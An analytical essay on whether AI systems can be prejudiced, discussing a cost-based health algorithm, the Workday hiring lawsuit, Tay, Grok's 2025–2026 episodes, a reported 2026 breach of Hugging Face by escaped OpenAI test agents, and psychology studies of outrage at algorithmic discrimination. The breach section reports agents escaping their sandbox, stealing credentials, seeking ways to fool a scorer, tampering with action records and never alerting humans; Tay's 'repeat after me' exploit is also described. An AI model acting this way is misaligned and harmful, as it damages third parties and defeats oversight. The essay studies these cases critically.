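Unlike experimenters, people investigating harm from a system in ordinary use often have to rely on what the company responsible chooses to publish. Even so, the causes of some of the best-documented cases are known, and they are very different from one another.

### An algorithm that predicted cost

American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so many systems use software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used commercial product in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

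The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and its users treated the prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. Cost is a poor measure of need when some people have less access to care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white people are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick members of racial minorities, so their bills are higher.

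Some invented figures show how this produces a racial gap. Suppose that at a certain level of sickness a white patient costs $10,000 a year and a Black patient $6,000, and that costs rise in proportion to sickness. If the programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $9,000, a white patient qualifies at 0.9 times that level of sickness, but a Black patient has to reach 1.5 times that level (1.5 × $6,000 = $9,000). The Black patients admitted will therefore tend to be sicker than the white patients admitted.

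*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the model predicted costs equally well for both groups, so an accuracy check would have found nothing wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* concludes that the decisive problem was a mismatch between the target (need) and the proxy (cost), not model bias in the conventional sense.

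On Scott's definition, a racist attitude distorts its holder's estimates, but this algorithm estimated what its developers had built it to estimate. People made the error by treating cost as a measure of need. The case is therefore good evidence of a racist effect, as structural accounts use the phrase, but no evidence of a racist attitude in the software. It also shows that a score can deepen inequality even when its purpose is to decide who gets help.

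It is less clear whether anyone was to blame. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that the data scientists may not have realised how far unequal access to care would affect a measure based on cost, and that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect past undertreatment. If so, they were negligent at most. Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate, so a better target was possible. They also warned that their findings might not apply elsewhere, because they had studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

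### A lawsuit over automated hiring

In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. The case is now before an American court.

No court has yet decided whether they do. In May 2025 the judge provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants, because Mobley had adequately alleged a unified policy of using the system to screen them. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) quotes the court as describing a unified policy to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". More than 15,000 people have since joined that claim. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to sue as a class over race,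 sex and disability as well (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). Workday opposed this in November, and the judge plans to hold a hearing in March.

The plaintiffs say that Workday's tools rely on records of past hiring. If so, the tools might be using past managers' choices to measure merit, a fault like that of the health-care algorithm, which used cost to measure need. An important difference is that Black patients' hospital bills were lower largely because of unequal access, whereas hiring records may contain the decisions of managers who disliked Black applicants. Garcia could then say that the managers' racism had infected the tools, even if nobody at Workday shared it.

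According to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi*, Workday replies that its technology considers only the qualifications a job requires, not protected characteristics such as ethnic origin or age, and that it tests its products rigorously for bias. Considering only qualifications would not be enough, because a qualification can act as a proxy for race. Rigorous testing would be a better answer if the results supported Workday's position. Workday also argues that the plaintiffs have not shown that it made hiring decisions for its customers.

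The lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explain that the plaintiffs are relying on disparate impact, so they may not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. If they win, the court will have ruled on the tools' effects and the company's liability without having to decide whether software can be prejudiced. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court accepted that Workday could count as an "agent" of the employers, because they had plausibly delegated to it the rejecting and advancing of candidates. An agent in this legal sense acts on somebody else's behalf, and the agent here is the company, not its program.

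Lawsuits may also end without revealing much about the software. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent decisions showing that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without the court deciding whether the employer used AI.

### Tay

Unlike the health-care algorithm, Microsoft's chatbot Tay insulted people openly. Microsoft released it on Twitter in 2016 in the character of a young American woman. By the end of its first day, it had praised Hitler, said that it hated Jews and wished death on feminists, and Microsoft took it offline.

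Part of the explanation is that users had discovered Tay would post whatever they wrote after "repeat after me", as the student newspaper The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reported. Such posts are not evidence of Tay's attitude, because users supplied the words. But eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that Tay went from parroting users to generating racially charged replies of its own. These replies are slightly better evidence, because something in Tay had to produce the words. Even so, Tay may have learned from a day of abuse only which words go together. Nothing in these reports suggests that Tay treated anybody differently because of race, or that it had a stable view of any group.

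Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users. Peter Lee, who led its research division, also admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Both explanations can be true, since the users intended the offence and Microsoft could have made it harder for them.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and, according to eWeek, linked Jewish surnames to anti-white activism. It was also accused of insulting Turkey's president, and a Turkish court ordered restrictions on access to its content.

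xAI said that a software update on the night of 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* also quotes Musk's explanation that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". And Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that over the preceding holiday weekend xAI had changed Grok's public instructions, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Czopek thinks that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably played a part too.

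All of these explanations could be true. A hostile post from a user, an instruction to be less cautious, and a model that had learned antisemitic stereotypes from its training text might each have been harmless without the others. This makes it hard to accept xAI's claim, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The update may well have triggered the posts, but the same instructions might have made another model merely rude. Researchers could test this by giving the old instructions to several models, and by giving Grok the same users' posts with and without those instructions.

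Grok's praise of Hitler is weaker evidence of an existing view than the same praise would be from a clerk whose employer had just told him not to worry about being politically correct. We would probably conclude that the clerk had admired Hitler all along, but a language model can produce many characters, and an instruction may select one of them instead of releasing a view that the model already held. Grok 4's behaviour a few days later supports this reading, because the model doesn't seem to have had an opinion before it searched for one. According to xAI's account, which Willison (2025) reproduces on his blog, when users asked the new model for its surname, it searched the internet, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave undesirable answers. When they asked what it thought about a topic, it reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then looked up what xAI or Musk had said.

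The apology refers to "our intent for @grok", so the company was apologising for its product. That seems right, since xAI wrote the instructions, released the update and could remove it. The apology appeared on the chatbot's X account, which is why some headlines said that Grok had apologised.

### Later episodes

Removing the old instructions did not end the problem. In June 2026 the Swedish television programme *Kalla fakta* published an investigation of Grok. Omni's *Judehat och drogtips hos Musks AI-tjänst Grok* reports that in one conversation Grok described Muslims as the visible enemy in the street and "Jewish networks" as an invisible enemy that had let them into Sweden. The update of July 2025 can't explain this. But reporters testing a chatbot for failures may lead it towards them, and a single conversation doesn't show how often Grok would say such things to users who didn't lead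 it.

An episode in August 2026 looks more like Tay's first day. Users on X put violent statements in their profiles, including a call for Musk's assassination, and then got Grok to repeat them. In November, *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Grok had criticised its owner for associating on X with someone the article calls a Nazi.

Grok's praise of Hitler in 2025 is not enough to show that it was a Nazi, any more than its criticism of Musk in 2026 is enough to show that it was an anti-Nazi. xAI may have changed the model in between, so these may not be the acts of one agent, and the setting may explain much of what Grok said in each case. A dispositionalist would want to know what Grok does across many ordinary conversations, and a handful of posts that became news because they were shocking is a very poor sample. The posts of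 July 2025 were still racist conduct, and Jewish users who read them had reason to be offended or frightened, whatever went on inside Grok.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents can also do harm without saying anything hateful. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing some of its models on a set of cybersecurity problems called ExploitGym when about 700 agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and obtained credentials and some internal data, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In an early account reported in The Record, Hugging Face said it had found no tampering with public models or data sets. The known harm was to a company's security and property, so the case is about disregard for other people's interests, not killing.

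OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to examine the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack seemed to be driven mainly by an interest in how the test was scored. Many of the agents had problems that could not be solved in the permitted way. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but believed the scoring program would reject answers obtained improperly. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them fool the program.

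The investigators also had AI agents go through the records of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour and label the reasons each had written down. An attacker could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
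| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The list does not include a wish to hurt Hugging Face or its staff. Adrien Carreira, an employee who helped write the company's own analysis, had already told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

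The later investigation makes it hard to believe that the models didn't know they were doing anything wrong, which Fortune's report in July had also suggested was possible. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another found it could delete or restart Hugging Face's running servers and held back because of the "huge ethical risks", but it kept using its stolen access. Such concerns rarely made much difference. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

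These details help place the agents between hostility and indifference. A hostile agent would have had a reason to delete the servers, and an indifferent one would have had no reason to hesitate. The agent that held back seems to have given Hugging Face's interests some weight but much too little, which is disregard. But this is only one agent, and it may have held back because deleting the servers would have interfered with its search. It might also have learned to write about ethical risks without caring about them. The remark about peers recalls the agents in Chen's experiments, which discriminated when they had seen others do so.

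The agents showed more obvious concern for one another. Many shared discoveries that did not raise their own scores, and some ended their own runs by taking risks for what they called the "collective". The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so. One explanation is that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, as one of its researchers pointed out, and that the agents saw no obvious way to reach a person. The pattern may not, therefore, reflect favouritism towards machines over people.

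OpenAI has the clearest responsibility. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face, and that it conceded some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The models were also running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had not asked for the attack, since the instructions told agents to solve each problem in one specified way. Negligence is therefore a more plausible charge than ill will.

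### What the agents' own words are worth

The finding on motive depends largely on what the agents wrote while they worked, which is better evidence than an answer to a reporter's question. After the episode in August 2026, users asked Grok what had gone wrong, and it blamed a "prompt-injection glitch", meaning text it was processing had acted as an instruction. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* found no statement from xAI confirming this. The diagnosis may be correct, but Grok could have produced it from other people's posts about the incident, without access to the cause.

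The agents that attacked Hugging Face had less reason to write for an audience. They tried hard to alter the records of their actions because they thought the scorer would read them, but they seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning. But written reasoning can omit what drives a decision, as Claude's did when it cheated under the influence of the "desperate" vector. The lack of malice in the agents' reasoning is therefore evidence against hostility but doesn't rule it out.

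The labels in the table may also be unreliable. The investigators had too many records to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They did not have time to check its labels carefully. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable. They saw no case in which it lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

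Even if read perfectly, the records would show only what the agents did in the situation they were in. Before this investigation, METR had listed what a full inquiry should establish, including, according to The Decoder, whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced their behaviour. Both questions were outside the agreed scope. Answering the first would best distinguish disregard from hostility. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model. The investigators could not run that model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

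## How people judge a machine that discriminates

If people ordinarily think of prejudice as including a motive, those who think machines have no motives should hesitate to call a machine prejudiced, and may be less angry when it discriminates. Psychologists can test this by describing the same discriminatory decision to two groups, telling one that a human made it and the other that a machine did.

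### Less anger at an algorithm

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reported eight studies with nearly 4,000 participants, mostly from North America. The main studies concerned gender and usually used a story about AeonTech, an invented software company that hired almost no women although many applied. In the story, an audit traced this to the first stage of selection, where either a human-resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm rated each application from one to five stars and systematically rated women lower. The researchers had in mind a real program that Amazon developed and scrapped, which marked down applicants whose CVs contained phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

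In the first study, participants rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 0 to 100. They largely agreed that the algorithm had discriminated (80 on average, against 89 for the human). They were much less sure that it was prejudiced. Agreement with the statements measuring prejudice, such as "is sexist" and "dislikes women", averaged 54 for the algorithm and 72 for the human. Participants thus seem to have separated what the algorithm did from why it did it. They also rated the algorithm as about twice as objective as the human.

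In the second study, which used the same story, 804 people rated how angry, outraged and disgusted they were at the discriminatory actions. Outrage averaged 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the human, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Bigman and colleagues call this the "algorithmic outrage deficit". Their first 240 participants had not shown a significant difference, so they recruited more. In replications, the deficit was 0.80 and 0.39 standard deviations for race discrimination and 0.34 for age discrimination. In another replication, with a broadly representative British sample of about 1,500 people, it was 0.26 for gender discrimination.

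The researchers then tested whether perceived prejudice accounted for the gap in outrage. Participants rated the algorithm 15.3 points lower on prejudice than the human. With the type of decision-maker held constant, each extra point of perceived prejudice was associated with 0.85 more points of outrage. Multiplying these figures gives about 13 points, slightly more than the 12.3-point gap in outrage, so the difference in perceived prejudice statistically accounts for the whole gap. But this calculation assumes that perceived prejudice causes outrage, and people may also attribute prejudice to something because it has made them angry.

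### Who made the machine, and who is judging

Changing the motive that people perceive is a better test of cause. In another study, some participants learned that the company behind the algorithm paid men more and was known as hostile to women. Others learned that women had founded the company and that it paid everyone equally. Both ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

| Who or what rated the applicants | Perceived prejudice | Outrage |
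|---|---|---|
| Human specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm from a sexist company | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Algorithm, makers not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Algorithm from an egalitarian company | 3.79 | 4.96 |

The algorithm from the sexist company provoked as much outrage as the human did. Participants may have assumed that the programmers' sexism had got into their program, much as Garcia says racism can infect an institution. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge the simpler possibility that people's dislike of the company spread to everything connected with it.

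They therefore ran a further study that left out the programmers and varied how human the algorithm seemed. In one description, it formed tastes and opinions from past applications, like a person on a hiring committee. In the other, it was a tool that extracted useful features from data. The humanlike description raised perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 out of 100, but outrage stayed at 52. The researchers suggest that human likeness also makes people more trusting and forgiving, which would cancel out the effect of the perceived prejudice. They had not predicted this result, so their explanation still needs to be tested.

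The judge's background matters too. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, the deficit was largest for those who said they knew most about AI, and those who said they knew least showed no detectable deficit. The deficit therefore doesn't seem to come from ignorance of how algorithms work, although people may misjudge their own knowledge. In the British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did. The difference among women was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance.

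### The mind people see in machines

In *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that people in China had weaker moral responses to discrimination based on education, age or gender when it came from an AI than when it came from a human. The gap was about twice as large for moral emotion and behaviour as for moral cognition. In the age scenario, the average cognition score was 4.78 for AI and 5.22 for humans, while the average emotion score was 4.44 for AI and 5.39 for humans. People may therefore judge a machine's discrimination almost as harshly as a human's but feel less about it and be less inclined to act.

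Psychologists often divide the mind that people see in others into agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to sense and feel. The Sentience Institute (2025) reports that 975 people rated 26 entities in the study *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025). They placed the agency of AI systems between that of inanimate objects and that of ants, and rated their experience low. The study found that perceived experience was relatively important when people made moral attributions to AI. This is some evidence that lay people connect moral judgement of machines with feeling as well as planning.

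The Chinese data can't show whether perceived experience or perceived agency matters more to how people judge discrimination. Moral responses correlated at 0.47 with perceived experience and at 0.48 with perceived efficacy, which roughly corresponds to agency. But these two perceptions correlated at 0.83 with each other, and both depended heavily on whether the decision-maker was human. Participants seldom saw a decision-maker as able to act but not feel, and separating the two effects would require such cases.

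People blame a machine more when they see a mind in it. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found this in three studies of real-life wrongs. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, one scenario involved software that labelled photographs in a racist way, and some participants read that the AI had a name, an age, a height and a hobby. Such details are poor evidence that the software despises anyone. The increased blame is compatible with the unchanged outrage in Bigman's study, because people can blame a program more for an act without being angrier about the act.

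In *Blame the Bot?*, Cui came closer to asking whether a machine is racist. The 224 participants, half of them white, read about biased hiring decisions made by a human or an AI. They blamed the human more than the AI, especially when the bias was blatant, as with racial slurs, and blamed the AI's trainers more when the AI was biased. They also rated how racist each scenario was, but not the agent's attitude. Cui's account is an online project summary, so it is weak evidence.

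The deficit can also reverse. In *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) showed 495 people pictures labelled as the work of either AI or human creators. Participants saw less bias in pictures of college students if these were attributed to AI, but they were more outraged by pictures of older people if they thought AI had made them. The reason is not obvious, but a fixed reluctance to be angry about what machines do cannot explain the deficit in hiring.

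### Disputes about the word "bias"

Real arguments about biased algorithms often become heated, unlike these experiments, in which people read a short story and answered questions. In *The Technology of Outrage*, Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024) begin with two claims they say many AI researchers accept, that people are algorithms and that algorithms cannot be biased. Together, these claims imply that people cannot be biased, which is absurd. As an example of the second claim, they quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote that learning algorithms can't be racist or sexist "any more than the formula y = ax + b can".

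Bridewell and colleagues argue that "bias" has several meanings. Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that let a program generalise from examples. A program that can fit only straight lines, for instance, will get a curve wrong however much data it has. Sample bias comes from unrepresentative data, such as training a face-recognition program only on light-skinned people. Systemic bias comes from society and can appear even in a representative sample, because the sample accurately records unequal treatment. Domingos's formula has inductive bias, since it can describe only straight lines, but it contains no social bias until somebody fits it to data. Bridewell and colleagues therefore limit the second claim to general learning algorithms that have not yet been trained on any data. The conclusion is then only that people have no social bias before they have any experience, which may be false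 but isn't absurd.

They suspect that the strong reactions come from worries about personhood. Some people are intellectually outraged because calling a program biased implies that it is more like a person than it is. Others are morally outraged that something with no conscience decides whom to hire or imprison. People subject to these decisions may feel political outrage because they have nobody to appeal to, as when a loan officer says that the computer rejected the application and nothing can be done.

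Bridewell and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, but one of Bigman's studies supports the part about moral outrage. Before participants heard of any discrimination, their outrage at AeonTech averaged 24 out of 100 if it screened applicants with an algorithm and 11 if it used a human. Some people evidently object to handing the screening to an algorithm at all. After participants learned of the discrimination, the averages were 64 and 60, which did not differ significantly.

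Bridewell and colleagues say that to be biased as a person can be, a system must represent alternatives, reason about which of them fit its norms, use that reasoning to decide, and act intentionally on the decision. They say that no AI system accused of bias did all this, and they would reserve the word "prejudice" for bias that implies personhood. Their claim about AI systems has dated quickly, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did much of this, at least in their written reasoning. The conditions also seem too strict for people, because an interviewer who instantly dislikes every Black candidate, without considering any alternative, would not meet them.

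Bridewell and colleagues' other argument relies on the psychologist Gordon Allport, who wrote that a person who can correct mistaken judgements in the light of new evidence is not prejudiced. They say that existing systems cannot correct themselves without retraining, and conclude that these systems aren't prejudiced either. But Allport's remark excuses only those who can correct themselves. The conclusion about machines follows only if prejudice also requires resisting evidence one could have accepted. Language models can now revise an answer when a user presents evidence, at least within a conversation, so some of them may meet even that requirement when they refuse to.

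### What the missing outrage shows

One explanation of the deficit is that most people think prejudice requires a motive that machines cannot have. If everyone thought this, participants should have rated the algorithm's prejudice close to zero. In Bigman's studies that used a 100-point scale, the average ratings were between 46 and 62. Participants may have disagreed with each other, since individual ratings varied widely. The averages also combine ratings of "is sexist" and "dislikes women", and a participant might accept the first because of what the algorithm did but reject the second. The results are therefore evidence against a shared concept of prejudice that excludes machines, but they don't show that people would call something prejudiced without thinking it has a motive.

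Another explanation is that people believe machines are less likely to have bad motives. Participants in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) saw AI as guided by reasons and humans as guided by emotions. *For Me or Against Me?* found that even people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer, and reacted less negatively, if it came from AI, though the decision need not have been discriminatory. The effect of the sexist programmers fits this explanation well, because participants changed their judgement when they had reason to suspect a bad motive. The reversal for pictures of older people also fits, since beliefs about AI may vary by task, whereas the meaning of "prejudice" presumably does not.

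The two explanations are compatible, since people may think both that prejudice needs a motive and that algorithms usually lack one. That would leave open whether the motive has to be felt. To test this, researchers could describe an algorithm that feels nothing but has the settled aim of keeping women out, and ask separately whether it is prejudiced, whether it wants to exclude women and whether it dislikes them. If most people said that it is prejudiced and wants to exclude women but does not dislike them, the ordinary concept of prejudice would require a motive but not a feeling.

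The deficit might instead be a mistake that protects companies. In Bigman's last study, 240 men judged whether AeonTech was liable for intentional discrimination. Their support for liability averaged 49 out of 100 when the algorithm had rated the applicants and 67 when the specialist had. But participants had read that this kind of claim requires discriminatory intent, so they could reasonably consider whether anyone had a motive. Bigman and colleagues do not call the deficit irrational, and they note that algorithms may unfairly discriminate less often than people do.

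People would make a clearer mistake if they inferred from an algorithm's decision that the people it rejected must be less able. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) cites earlier work in which people endorsed stereotypes more readily after an algorithm had made an unfair decision, and warns that the public may underreact to discrimination by algorithms. One of Bigman's studies found no sign of this effect on stereotypes, as participants gave almost the same low rating to the claim that men are statistically better at mathematics whether an algorithm or a human had discriminated.

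Evidence that companies escape blame is also mixed. *Blaming Humans and Machines* found that discrimination increased blame of the AI's developer and user but, contrary to the researchers' expectation, not of the AI itself. When Joo's participants had to divide blame among several parties, they tended to assign less to the company if the AI seemed more human. This method may exaggerate the effect, because any extra blame for the AI has to be taken from another party.

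The largest of these studies, *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands. They held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by humans, but assigned more responsibility when an organisation had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had. If people judge private companies the same way, they would blame a bank less for discrimination by a lending agent it had bought than for the same discrimination by one it had built.
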